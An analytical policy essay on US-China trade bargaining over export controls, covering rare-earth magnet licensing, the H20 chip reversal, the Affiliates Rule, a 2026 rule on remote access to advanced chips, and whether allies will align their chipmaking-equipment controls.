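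Trump announced his tariffs on 2 April. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which required licences to export seven rare earths and related alloys, compounds and magnets. The order took effect the same day and covered every destination. The announcement cited national security and non-proliferation as the reasons and did not mention tariffs. But China Daily reported that Beijing announced it alongside a 34% tariff on all American goods and penalties on 16 American organisations. By 9 April, the day of BIS's letter to Nvidia about the H20, the new American tariff stood at 125%.

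The two governments published their Geneva deal on 12 May. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each agreed to cut its new tariff to 10% for 90 days. China also agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The text did not name rare earths. Washington evidently thought they were covered, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) said China would "eliminate retaliation". Beijing could disagree, because it had written the licensing order as a worldwide security measure. Washington promised nothing about its own export controls.

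The next day BIS published its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in goods that someone knows to be involved in an export violation. BIS said that Chinese companies had probably designed or made their advanced AI chips in violation of American rules. It listed Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that anyone in any country who used them without permission risked fines and prison. BIS could say it was only explaining an existing rule, and nothing in the Geneva text forbade that. To Beijing it looked like a new attack on China's leading chip designer within a day of a truce.

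CSIS writes that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely. However, China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, including 46 tonnes to the United States, according to customs figures in *China rare earth magnet exports jump 158% after trade truce*, a Bloomberg report. These totals cover the whole month, so exports of magnets, or of the raw metals, could still have stopped after the 13th. It is also unclear whether Beijing was retaliating for the guidance or had never meant to speed up its licences.

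Washington's countermeasures began with letters dated 23 May, in which BIS told Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and Enterprise Products Partners, a Houston energy company, that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys, another maker of design software, received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). Such "is informed" letters usually name particular customers. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called this use of them novel because BIS treated China itself as the risk and so covered every Chinese buyer of the software.

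BIS applied the same reasoning to ethane. It told Enterprise Products Partners that the risk of the Chinese military using it was unacceptable, according to the company's regulatory filing, *Form 8-K* (2025). On 3 June BIS announced that it intended to refuse licences for three ethane cargoes, according to the company's *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025). The Commerce Department also revoked some existing licences for jet-engine and nuclear technology. TTNews reported that it sometimes did so without telling the other agencies that normally take part.

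By then China had complained publicly. On 2 June its Commerce Ministry said that the Ascend guidance, the software curbs and an American plan to revoke Chinese students' visas "seriously violate the consensus" reached in Geneva (Fortune, 2025).

The negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June (White House, *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm*, 2025). Trump announced afterwards that China would supply magnets "up front". According to TTNews, Washington was ready to tighten its controls on jet-engine parts or target more Chinese companies if China did not deliver the magnets.

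Washington delivered its side of the bargain in stages. On 25 June BIS allowed Enterprise Products Partners to load ethane, carry it overseas and anchor in a foreign port, but not to unload it in China, according to the letter published with the company's *Form 8-K* (2025). Two days later Bessent said that the two governments had signed the deal and that he was confident "the magnets will flow", Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025) report in *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of ‘de-escalation’*. On 2 July BIS withdrew the software requirement, as a Cadence filing quoted by TheFly (2025) confirms, and the ethane requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (2025).

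The June letter solved a problem of trust, because neither government had to complete its side of the deal before it saw the other begin. Tankers take weeks to reach China, so by letting them sail, Washington could show Beijing that relief was coming and still be able to stop the cargo at the dock. Meanwhile, China was approving magnet licences.

### What each side gave and got

The table lists the concessions of May to July 2025 and compares the result with the position on 1 April, before the trade war escalated.

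| Concession | Who made it | Compared with 1 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the new general tariff from 125% to 10% (Geneva) | Washington | 10 points higher |
| Cut the retaliatory tariff to 10% (Geneva) | Beijing | 10 points higher |
| Approve eligible export licences for rare earths (London) | Beijing | Stricter: exporters had not needed these licences |
| Drop the licence requirement for design software (London) | Washington | The same |
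| Drop the licence requirement for ethane (London) | Washington | The same |
| Stop trying to revoke Chinese students' visas (London) | Washington | The same |
| Promise licences for the H20 (July; China denies that it was part of the deal) | Washington | Stricter: Nvidia had not needed a licence |

Washington gave up curbs that were less than six weeks old and regained part of a supply that had been unrestricted in March. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the London talks were about "getting to full compliance" with the Geneva agreement. By his account, Washington used the curbs to obtain something China had already promised.

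The magnet figures look better for Washington if the comparison starts in May. Shipments to the United States rose from 46 tonnes that month to 353 in June, an increase that Reuters' *China’s exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June* (2025) puts at 660%. Some of this was a general recovery, because China's magnet exports to all countries rose to 3,188 tonnes, and those to countries other than the United States rose to about 2.4 times their May level. If shipments to the United States had grown at that same rate, they would have reached about 110 tonnes. The other 240 or so suggest that Beijing favored the United States.

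It is harder to say which American action persuaded Beijing. The United States lifted its curbs on software and ethane in the same package that withdrew its threat to students' visas, and the lower tariffs agreed in Geneva were due to expire in August if talks failed. Trump and Xi had also spoken by phone before the London meeting. The curbs probably helped, since the Chinese ministry described the deal as exchanging licence approvals for an end to American restrictions, but nobody can show that China would have held the magnets back without them.

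Shipments in June 2025 were still 52% below those of a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable, which implies roughly 735 tonnes in June 2024. Supply has not clearly recovered since. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that China exported more magnets in the first half of 2026 than ever before while holding back supplies to the United States. American buyers received 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13% less than a year before and 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but Hsiao attributes the pattern more to Beijing's discretion than to demand.

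China kept its licensing system throughout, so it can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing anything. Kurtenbach and Weissert noted this flexibility as early as June 2025. When Beijing announces relief, it sets an end date. In November 2026 it extended its pause on a later set of rare-earth curbs by only two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*).

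Washington kept the extra 10% tariff, which China matched, and the Ascend guidance, which the Chinese ministry was still protesting in mid-July. It had neither on 1 April, but neither was a concession China made in return for lifting the curbs. China also agreed in June to regulate two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, but Washington was pressing for that with a separate 20% tariff.

The London deal therefore limited the damage from China's licensing without reversing it. That can still justify the temporary controls, because a government facing factory closures has to compare a deal with what would have happened without one. Negotiators could not reasonably have expected Beijing to forget that restricting rare earths had worked. But the result supports only the claim that temporary controls can help restore part of a supply that the other side has cut.

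### What did the H20 reversal buy?

On 14 July, twelve days after BIS lifted the curbs on software and ethane, Nvidia said that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. The American account of the H20's role in the trade talks rests on Lutnick's remark about the magnets deal, which Wccftech transcribes, and on Bessent, who called the H20 a "negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". But the Geneva statement contains no American commitment on export controls, and TTNews reported in June that controls had not been up for negotiation there.

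China's Commerce Ministry gave its account in a statement of 18 July, which Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) translates in full. The ministry said that in early July the United States had "reciprocally lifted" the restrictions discussed in London. Separately, it said that Washington had "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales. Geopolitechs reads this to mean that the London deal covered design software, ethane and aircraft engines but not the H20. The ministry did not explicitly say that China had never asked for the chip, and it urged Washington in the same statement to keep removing restrictions, so it still cared about access.

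The H20 concession probably won little, because magnet shipments had already recovered sharply in June. If American negotiators privately promised the chip in London, the promise may have contributed to that recovery. If Washington decided in July, the concession can only have persuaded China to continue what it was already doing. MiningMX's figures imply that shipments reached about 590 tonnes in August 2025, well above June's 353, but that increase may have been part of the same recovery.

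Beijing's later behaviour also suggests that it conceded little for access to the H20. By 12 August Chinese authorities had told a range of companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The H20 may have been valuable to private Chinese companies, and Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales. Still, a government is unlikely to concede much for a product and then discourage its own companies from using it.

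Bessent's reasons for the sale are also hard to reconcile. He called the H20 a negotiating chip, but said in the same interview that Washington would license it if Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent. Applied consistently, that rule ties sales to Huawei's progress, and the more closely Washington follows it, the less it can demand in return.

In August Bessent made a better argument. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025), he said that Washington could negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national-security issue. The ideal concession would be a chip that Chinese companies value highly and that adds nothing to Chinese military power. Whether the H20 was such a chip is disputed. In April the US government had told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. John Moolenaar, the Republican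 chairman of the House committee on China, said that the chip had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek.

Rhodium Group noted at the time that the White House could tighten or loosen the remaining licence requirement, much as China does with rare earths. The threat of restricting H20 chip sales may have given the US some leverage, but on the available evidence, allowing those sales in exchange for magnets gained it little or nothing.

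### Controls created for trading

When BIS dropped the ethane curbs, it only restored purchases that China could have made in April. Critics often cite this decision and the H20 reversal together as signs that the government will trade security for economic concessions, but someone can object to the H20 reversal on security grounds without objecting to trading away the ethane curbs.

Defenders can go further and argue that controls created for trading protect the others. If Washington can offer to lift controls on ethane and design software, it does not have to offer advanced chips. This is roughly what happened in London, where Washington kept high-end chips out of the talks although Nvidia's chief executive had urged it to reverse its chip controls. Tariffs might have served the same purpose, but Washington had just agreed in Geneva to suspend most of its new ones, and raising them again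 would have openly broken that deal. The Geneva text did not stop Washington from using export controls as pressure.

But such controls hurt the country that imposes them. According to figures in Enterprise's May filing, China bought about 46% of American ethane exports in 2024 and 40% of what passed through the company's own terminal. Tankers sat idle at American ports. Enterprise's co-chief executive, Jim Teague, said that such actions "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire" (Blum, 2025, *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration’s ethane export ban to China*). Teague had an obvious interest in exporting ethane, but Beijing could also see the idle tankers and reasonably doubt that Washington would keep the controls in place for long.

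Design software gave Washington more leverage because Chinese chip designers relied on it. But according to CSIS, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies during the ban and kept up the effort after it ended. Washington can probably use this kind of threat at most a few times before the target is prepared for it.

A tradable control also protects other controls only if Beijing accepts it as a concession. Beijing knows that Washington gives up no security by dropping a month-old curb on ethane, and it may hold out for something better. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official now at CNAS, had no strong view on whether the May curbs mattered for security, but he was concerned that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China and others would keep pushing. Just Security argues that by using ethane this way, the negotiators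 signalled that the restrictions on China's chip industry might be negotiable too.

The H20 reversal five weeks after London seems to bear this out, but Nvidia had been lobbying hard for it, and its chief executive had met Trump days before the announcement. Washington might well have released the chip even if it had never restricted ethane exports. The London curbs kept high-end chips out of one negotiation, but they could not stop an administration that had its own reasons to sell them.

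## Does bargaining encourage Chinese hostage-taking?

The London deal of June 2025 brought American factories some magnets, but it also showed Beijing that cutting off magnets could get export controls lifted. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025), an Australian commentary on the H20 decision, warned that giving ground on technology controls might encourage Beijing to make new demands. Withholding something the other side needs until it makes concessions is hostage-taking, and the usual objection to paying ransoms is that it encourages more hostage-taking.

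The argument implies two predictions about export controls. First, if Washington has loosened a control to get minerals back, Beijing should think withholding minerals is more likely to work, and so retaliate against controls it would previously have tolerated. Second, because export controls are now part of a truce, Beijing should object to each new one as a breach, even if Washington adopts it for reasons unrelated to trade.

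How much Beijing should learn from a deal or two depends on what it believed before. In the invented example used earlier, retaliation is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 20%. If Beijing starts as though it had seen retaliation work once in ten attempts, one success raises its estimate to two in eleven, or 18%, which is still too low. A second raises it to three in twelve, or 25%, which is high enough. But if Beijing starts as though it had seen ten successes in a hundred attempts, two more raise its estimate only to 12%, and its behaviour should not change. The argument that bargaining encourages hostage-taking is therefore strongest if Beijing had little idea before 2025 of what withholding minerals could achieve.

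### China's retaliation before 2025

Beijing may have used exports as leverage as early as 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands both countries claim. Japanese importers soon reported that China had stopped shipping them rare earths. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and it had already cut its export quotas for all countries in July, so outsiders still disagree about how much of the shortage was deliberate. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but shipments did not return to normal until about November, which suggests that any deliberate cutoff was not meant only to secure his release.

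Japan had no technology control to lift, so the episode isn't evidence of how China responds to such controls. But Beijing learned early from it that withholding rare earths could both help and hurt China. Japan released the captain, then financed an Australian mining company to reduce its dependence on China.

China spent the following years building a legal system for this kind of pressure. In 2020 it adopted an export control law modelled heavily on the American one, according to CSIS. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, would require licences from 1 August. That October, three days after Washington widened its chip controls, China announced similar requirements for graphite, a battery material. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the American measures, described an "intensifying cycle of retribution" that the Biden administration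 assumed it could manage through diplomacy.

The clearest case came in December 2024. On 2 December BIS announced another expansion of the chip controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The package also put 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. China responded the next day by banning exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The same order banned dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States in general, and tightened checks on graphite.

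Beijing could hardly have expected this to get the chip controls lifted, because the Biden administration had refused to trade them and had seven weeks left in office. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy memo written that week, said that Beijing might go on to target American companies while leaving itself room to react to Trump's policies.

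Retaliation of this kind is a reprisal. It punishes a government for one step in the hope of deterring the next, so it can make sense even if the first step is irreversible. In a bid for concessions, a government offers to lift its measures in return for something, which makes sense only if the other government might agree. American bargaining makes such bids more attractive, but it gives Beijing no new reason for reprisals. China was already retaliating against controls that were not negotiable, so it would probably continue if Washington stopped trading controls for concessions.

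Bargaining also cannot explain all of the later escalation. In April 2025 China moved from controlling minor metals to controlling rare earths, and from restricting exports to one country to requiring licences for every destination. This was by far its biggest escalation up to then, and China was responding to tariffs, before Washington had traded any of its chip controls.

Still, a government can later trade away a restriction it imposed in reprisal. As part of the Busan truce in November 2025, China suspended the second clause of its December 2024 order for a year. It kept the first clause, which bans supplying the American military. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) reports that this ban is still in force. In practice, Beijing thus distinguishes a restriction it will trade from one it won't, much as American analysts want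 Washington to do.

### The Affiliates Rule

The argument's first real test came in October 2025, because by then Beijing had seen its rare-earth licences work. On 30 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the Affiliates Rule. The rule covered companies at least half owned by listed ones, so it restricted many Chinese businesses without naming them.

China answered on 9 October with a regime that copied several American methods. CSIS compares it to the US foreign direct product rule because China claimed authority over goods made in other countries if they contained Chinese rare earths. The regime also required a licence for foreign goods above a set share of Chinese content and included its own 50% ownership rule. A foreign manufacturer using a Chinese magnet might have needed Beijing's permission to sell its product to a third country.

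Within weeks both governments backed down. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security), and China also suspended its rules on content, foreign-made goods and ownership for a year.

The dispute over the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence for the hostage-taking argument. Four months after London, Beijing answered the new rule with a much larger threat than before, and Washington suspended the rule about six weeks after publishing it. Unlike the curb on ethane, the rule had an obvious security purpose. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would suspend even a security control if the threat was big enough.

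But the same events fit a reprisal. The Affiliates Rule threatened far more companies than an ordinary listing, so a government that retaliates in proportion to the harm would have responded strongly too. Beijing also had to give up its new regime in return, which left both sides roughly where they had been in September. Officials are unlikely to have drafted such an elaborate regime in nine days, so they had probably prepared it earlier and were waiting for an occasion. Their success in June may have encouraged them to prepare it, but they had been developing such tools since 2020.

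### The controls that Washington held back

If fear of retaliation stops Washington from adopting new controls, Beijing does not need to retaliate. A list of Chinese countermeasures would then understate China's leverage, and the controls Washington did not adopt would be better evidence of it.

Officials were already hesitating to impose new controls in the summer of 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told the Commerce Department to develop controls on components for chipmaking machines, which China needs to build its own machines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said soon afterwards that he was unsure when such controls would come. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems ‘Hesitant’ to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks*, he said the administration feared reigniting a trade war in which its hand was "perhaps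 not as strong as they thought it was".

Additions to the Entity List stopped after Busan. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, although an interagency committee had approved the listings in 2025. Its two sources said the administration was trying not to escalate tensions with Beijing. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been avoiding Chinese listings since late 2025. It also quotes Philip Luck of CSIS as saying the list had not gone so long without an addition in more than a decade. BIS did not answer the report directly, but said it used the Entity List and other tools every day.

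In *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, Curi and Caputo (2026) found from the government's official journal that, by 11 November, BIS had gone more than a year without adding Chinese companies to its export control lists. Two years earlier, it had been adding them by the hundred.

*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted an expert who called the delay, if true, "a positive signal" for relations. China did not need to make an open threat to get this result, and it does not appear to have made a separate concession for it.

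The delays had other causes besides fear of China. Curi and Caputo describe a long dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and is accused of diverting some to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. The reporters' sources say White House and intelligence officials had been pressing the Commerce Department to act against Megaspeed since the fall of 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept undoing their efforts because he feared a wider trade war. The reporters also cite a New York Times report that Kessler had dropped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A department that wanted to please Nvidia might have delayed even without Chinese threats.

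The effect of bargaining is also hard to separate from that of China's market power. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. Any administration that had watched car factories run short of magnets in 2025 would have been reluctant to provoke another shortage. CSIS nevertheless argues that the controls on China stopped because export controls had become part of the negotiations. Bargaining probably did add to that reluctance, because since Busan a new listing has put at risk soybean sales, fentanyl controls and a tariff truce as well as mineral supplies, all of which have defenders in Washington.

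### The November 2026 rule

The freeze ended on 16 November 2026, when BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7% (The Straits Times).

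The rule addresses both routes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across data centres linked to work as one. That equals about 760 H200 chips. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

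To stop smuggling, the United States also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Bureau of Industry and Security officials see a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this group. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. BIS will review licence applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case rather than presume denial. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can therefore make the rule strict or mild through its licensing decisions, without changing the text.

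Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, told Reuters that the rule would have a much bigger impact than adding one company to the Entity List (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The same article reports that while the Commerce Department put off replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

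The push for tighter controls came from outside the Commerce Department. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) uses six senior sources to reconstruct an Oval Office meeting on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted to act against companies suspected of diverting chips. Lutnick alone objected, warning that this "will start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump sided with them, as he had in May and August, but by 11 November the department had still not acted. A spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day and would not immediately comment on the other claims.

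Two days later Bessent made the dispute public, saying that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments had all wanted to restrict Megaspeed but "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). When the new rule appeared, the Commerce Department distanced itself from it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited it to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

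The officials who pushed for the rule had a clear security motive, since renting a chip abroad gives a Chinese developer much the same computing power as owning one. They had been making similar arguments for a year, but in November the politics changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of selling chips to China, resigned after reports of an affair with a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. Koren said the revelations had put Huang's whole argument into question. Trump did not sound committed to the new policy. He told reporters that one of his secretaries wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both views were acceptable.

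### China's response

The second prediction of the hostage-taking argument came true at once. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry said the American measures departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "typical economic coercion" that ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries" (ChinaTechNews.com, *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

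Beijing had long accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Its charge that a control broke a promise is newer. The ministry first made it in the dispute over Huawei's chips after the Geneva talks. Neither government has published a promise by Washington to adopt no new controls. Beijing may be relying on a private assurance, or only on the year in which Washington behaved as if it had given one. Either way, the charge lets Beijing present any retaliation as enforcing the truce.

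The first prediction, that Beijing would retaliate more readily, has so far failed. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only if the United States were to "insist on going its own way". Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the December 2024 ban expire on 27 November, which would have stopped exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States again without any new announcement. It extended the suspension on 24 November instead. As far as press reports show, it had taken no countermeasure by early December.

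The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, 17 days after the rest of the truce expires, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Beijing can therefore wait to see whether Washington renews the tariff truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule before deciding whether to keep its mineral controls suspended.

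People who think bargaining has done little harm can point out that Washington has just adopted one of its broadest chip controls during a truce, three days before a summit. If Beijing had become confident that withholding minerals works, it should have withheld them then. Beijing also kept to the truce in other ways. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets on the day of the extension or shortly after, which helped to meet a pledge from the May summit. On this view, Washington chose the year-long freeze and could reverse it at any time.

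Washington did not find that choice easy. It adopted the rule only after a lost election, a spy scandal and an open quarrel between two cabinet secretaries, although much of the administration had reason to want it all along. One rule adopted in such circumstances is weak evidence that BIS can again issue controls routinely.

Others think Beijing is saving its response, and Zhao Minghao's remark that it could still escalate supports this view. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, said the response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies, which nobody can judge until BIS starts to grant or refuse licences. Beijing also has reasons to wait that are unrelated to chips. Greer expects to finish an investigation of Chinese overcapacity by the end of the year. That could lead to new tariffs, and Beijing may want to keep its strongest threat for them. Xi must also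 prepare for a Communist Party congress in 2027 and would probably like relations with Washington to stay calm until then.

A third possibility is that Beijing has held back from retaliating because it expects relief anyway. By the time of the extension, Trump had helped to bring Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China whatever others in Washington want. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, and The Straits Times found no evidence of a link between the two. But if Beijing is being patient because it expects Trump to soften the rule through generous licensing, it does not take the control very seriously.

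The second and third explanations seem more likely than the first because both account for Beijing extending the pause by only two months. They can also both be true, since Beijing can hope for mild enforcement and keep its leverage over minerals in case enforcement is stricter.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Events over the next few months should help answer this question. The truce ends on 10 January, the minerals pause ends on 27 January, and the licensing deadline for existing data centres is 17 February. If BIS refuses most of the licences and China still renews its pause, the case that bargaining has disabled American controls will look much weaker. If China lets the pause lapse and offers to restore it in return for changes to the rule, it will have acted as the hostage-taking argument predicts. If BIS approves most applications and China stays quiet, outsiders will learn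 little, because Beijing will have received relief without needing to ask for it.

Over a longer period, the two kinds of retaliation should leave different patterns.

| Event | If China is mainly bidding for concessions | If China is mainly taking reprisals |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a control that the president cannot lift | A weaker response than to a similar BIS rule | About the same response |
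| BIS resumes small additions to the Entity List | Retaliation even where the harm to China is slight | Retaliation in proportion to the harm |
| China announces a new restriction | It says, publicly or privately, what would end it | It sets no terms |
| Washington refuses several times to trade a control | Retaliation becomes rarer | Retaliation continues |

The bill to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips could provide the first of these tests. If it becomes law, Trump will have much less to offer Xi on those chips. If China then cuts off minerals anyway, it is more likely to be punishing the United States than negotiating with it. The test is imperfect, because Beijing might hope to frighten Congress into repealing the law or to win an unrelated concession from Trump.

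The last test would take longer and cost more, because Washington would have to refuse a deal during a real shortage, perhaps with factories closing, and then do so again. No administration has tried this since China restricted rare earths in April 2025, so Beijing has not yet seen its strongest threat fail.

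## Will allies adopt controls that Washington may trade away?

Washington can stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, but it needs other governments' help to stop China from making its own. Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never shipped one to China. It still sells China some older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can also produce AI chips. China's own lithography makers meet only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of transatlantic export controls.

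If Washington controls only American tools, Chinese factories can buy from Japanese and European suppliers instead. Senator Ricketts's office (2026), which is promoting a bill on chipmaking equipment, says allied companies' tools are already replacing American ones.

Copying the American controls is expensive for an ally. China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026) discuss a figure of 33% in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a set of Dutch parliamentary questions and answers. ASML expected the share to fall to about 20% in 2026. An ally also risks Chinese retaliation, which can hurt industries unrelated to advanced chips. Governments are more likely to accept the lost sales and the risk of retaliation if they expect Washington to keep its controls for as long as they keep theirs.

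### Persuasion and pressure before 2025

CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) dates the effort to 2018, when the first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader equipment controls on its own and pressed the Dutch and Japanese to follow. The three governments reached a deal in 2023. According to Just Security, it barred the most advanced immersion DUV machines from all of China and required licences for older models.

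The foreign direct product rule let Washington apply pressure, because advanced chipmaking machines contain American technology wherever a company assembles them. A company that sells one without the licence BIS requires risks losing access to that technology. If the Dutch government had refused to adopt the controls, ASML would still have lost sales, and American officials would have decided which machines it could sell.

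The Dutch government also had its own reasons for controlling chip equipment. It told the lower house of parliament that the controls were meant partly to prevent unwanted strategic dependence and to preserve Dutch technological leadership (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The second aim is at least partly commercial, so a commercial motive in Washington would hardly have surprised the Dutch government.

The Dutch government announced its measures on 8 March 2023 and called them country-neutral, meaning that they did not single out China, but China still objected. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023) is the government's reply to a newspaper report, published twelve days after the announcement, that Beijing had warned the Dutch cabinet. Chinese companies also stockpiled older machines in the months before the Dutch rules changed, so Washington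 lost part of what it wanted because alignment was slow.

### Why trading might put allies off

Just Security argued in October 2025 that European and Asian governments would be even more reluctant to adopt strong controls if Washington might later negotiate the same controls away. An ally that adopted controls Washington later dropped would have angered Beijing for nothing and lost sales while the controls lasted. It could also lose customers for good if American companies heard about the reversal first and returned to China sooner.

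CNAS also objects that it is unfair for Washington to want Dutch and Japanese companies to give up Chinese revenue while Nvidia may sell some advanced chips there. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed H200 applications case by case, but Congress is considering a bill that would have allies review equipment sales under a presumption of denial. One security argument for treating chips and equipment differently is that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a machine lets China keep making new ones. ASML shareholders may still notice that the looser policy applies to the American product.

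CSIS also thinks that when Washington visibly trades controls for economic concessions, allies question the purpose of any control it proposes next. Chatham House is more concerned that companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot easily plan investments around a policy that the White House loosens while Congress tries to tighten it.

These are all analysts' accounts of what allies think, mostly written in Washington. They are plausible, but allied governments were not fully convinced of American motives before 2025 either. In 2024 a member of the Dutch lower house asked how the government would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in America's economic struggle with China. The minister answered that the Netherlands made its own decisions about national security. Doubts about American motives did not prevent alignment, since both the Netherlands and Japan tightened their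 controls in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

One reason may be that pressure reduces the need for trust. Suppose an ally would lose 30 by aligning, through lost sales and Chinese retaliation, and a joint control is worth 50 to its security, but only if Washington keeps its own controls. The ally should then align willingly if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Washington will keep them. Now suppose the ally would lose 20 by refusing, because Washington would use the foreign direct product rule against its companies. Aligning is then the better choice if the ally thinks that chance is above 20%.

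But the ally also has to believe the threat. If it sees only an even chance that Washington would follow through, the expected penalty for refusing falls to 10, and the ally needs 40% confidence before it aligns. A government that trades controls away might also trade away or waive the penalty for not copying them. Bargaining can therefore weaken pressure as well as persuasion, though it probably weakens pressure less.

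### The MATCH Act

Since April 2026 Congress has been considering the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would pressure allies to bring their equipment controls into line with Washington's within 150 days. If they didn't make enough progress, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The administration could use a national-security waiver to allow more time for talks.

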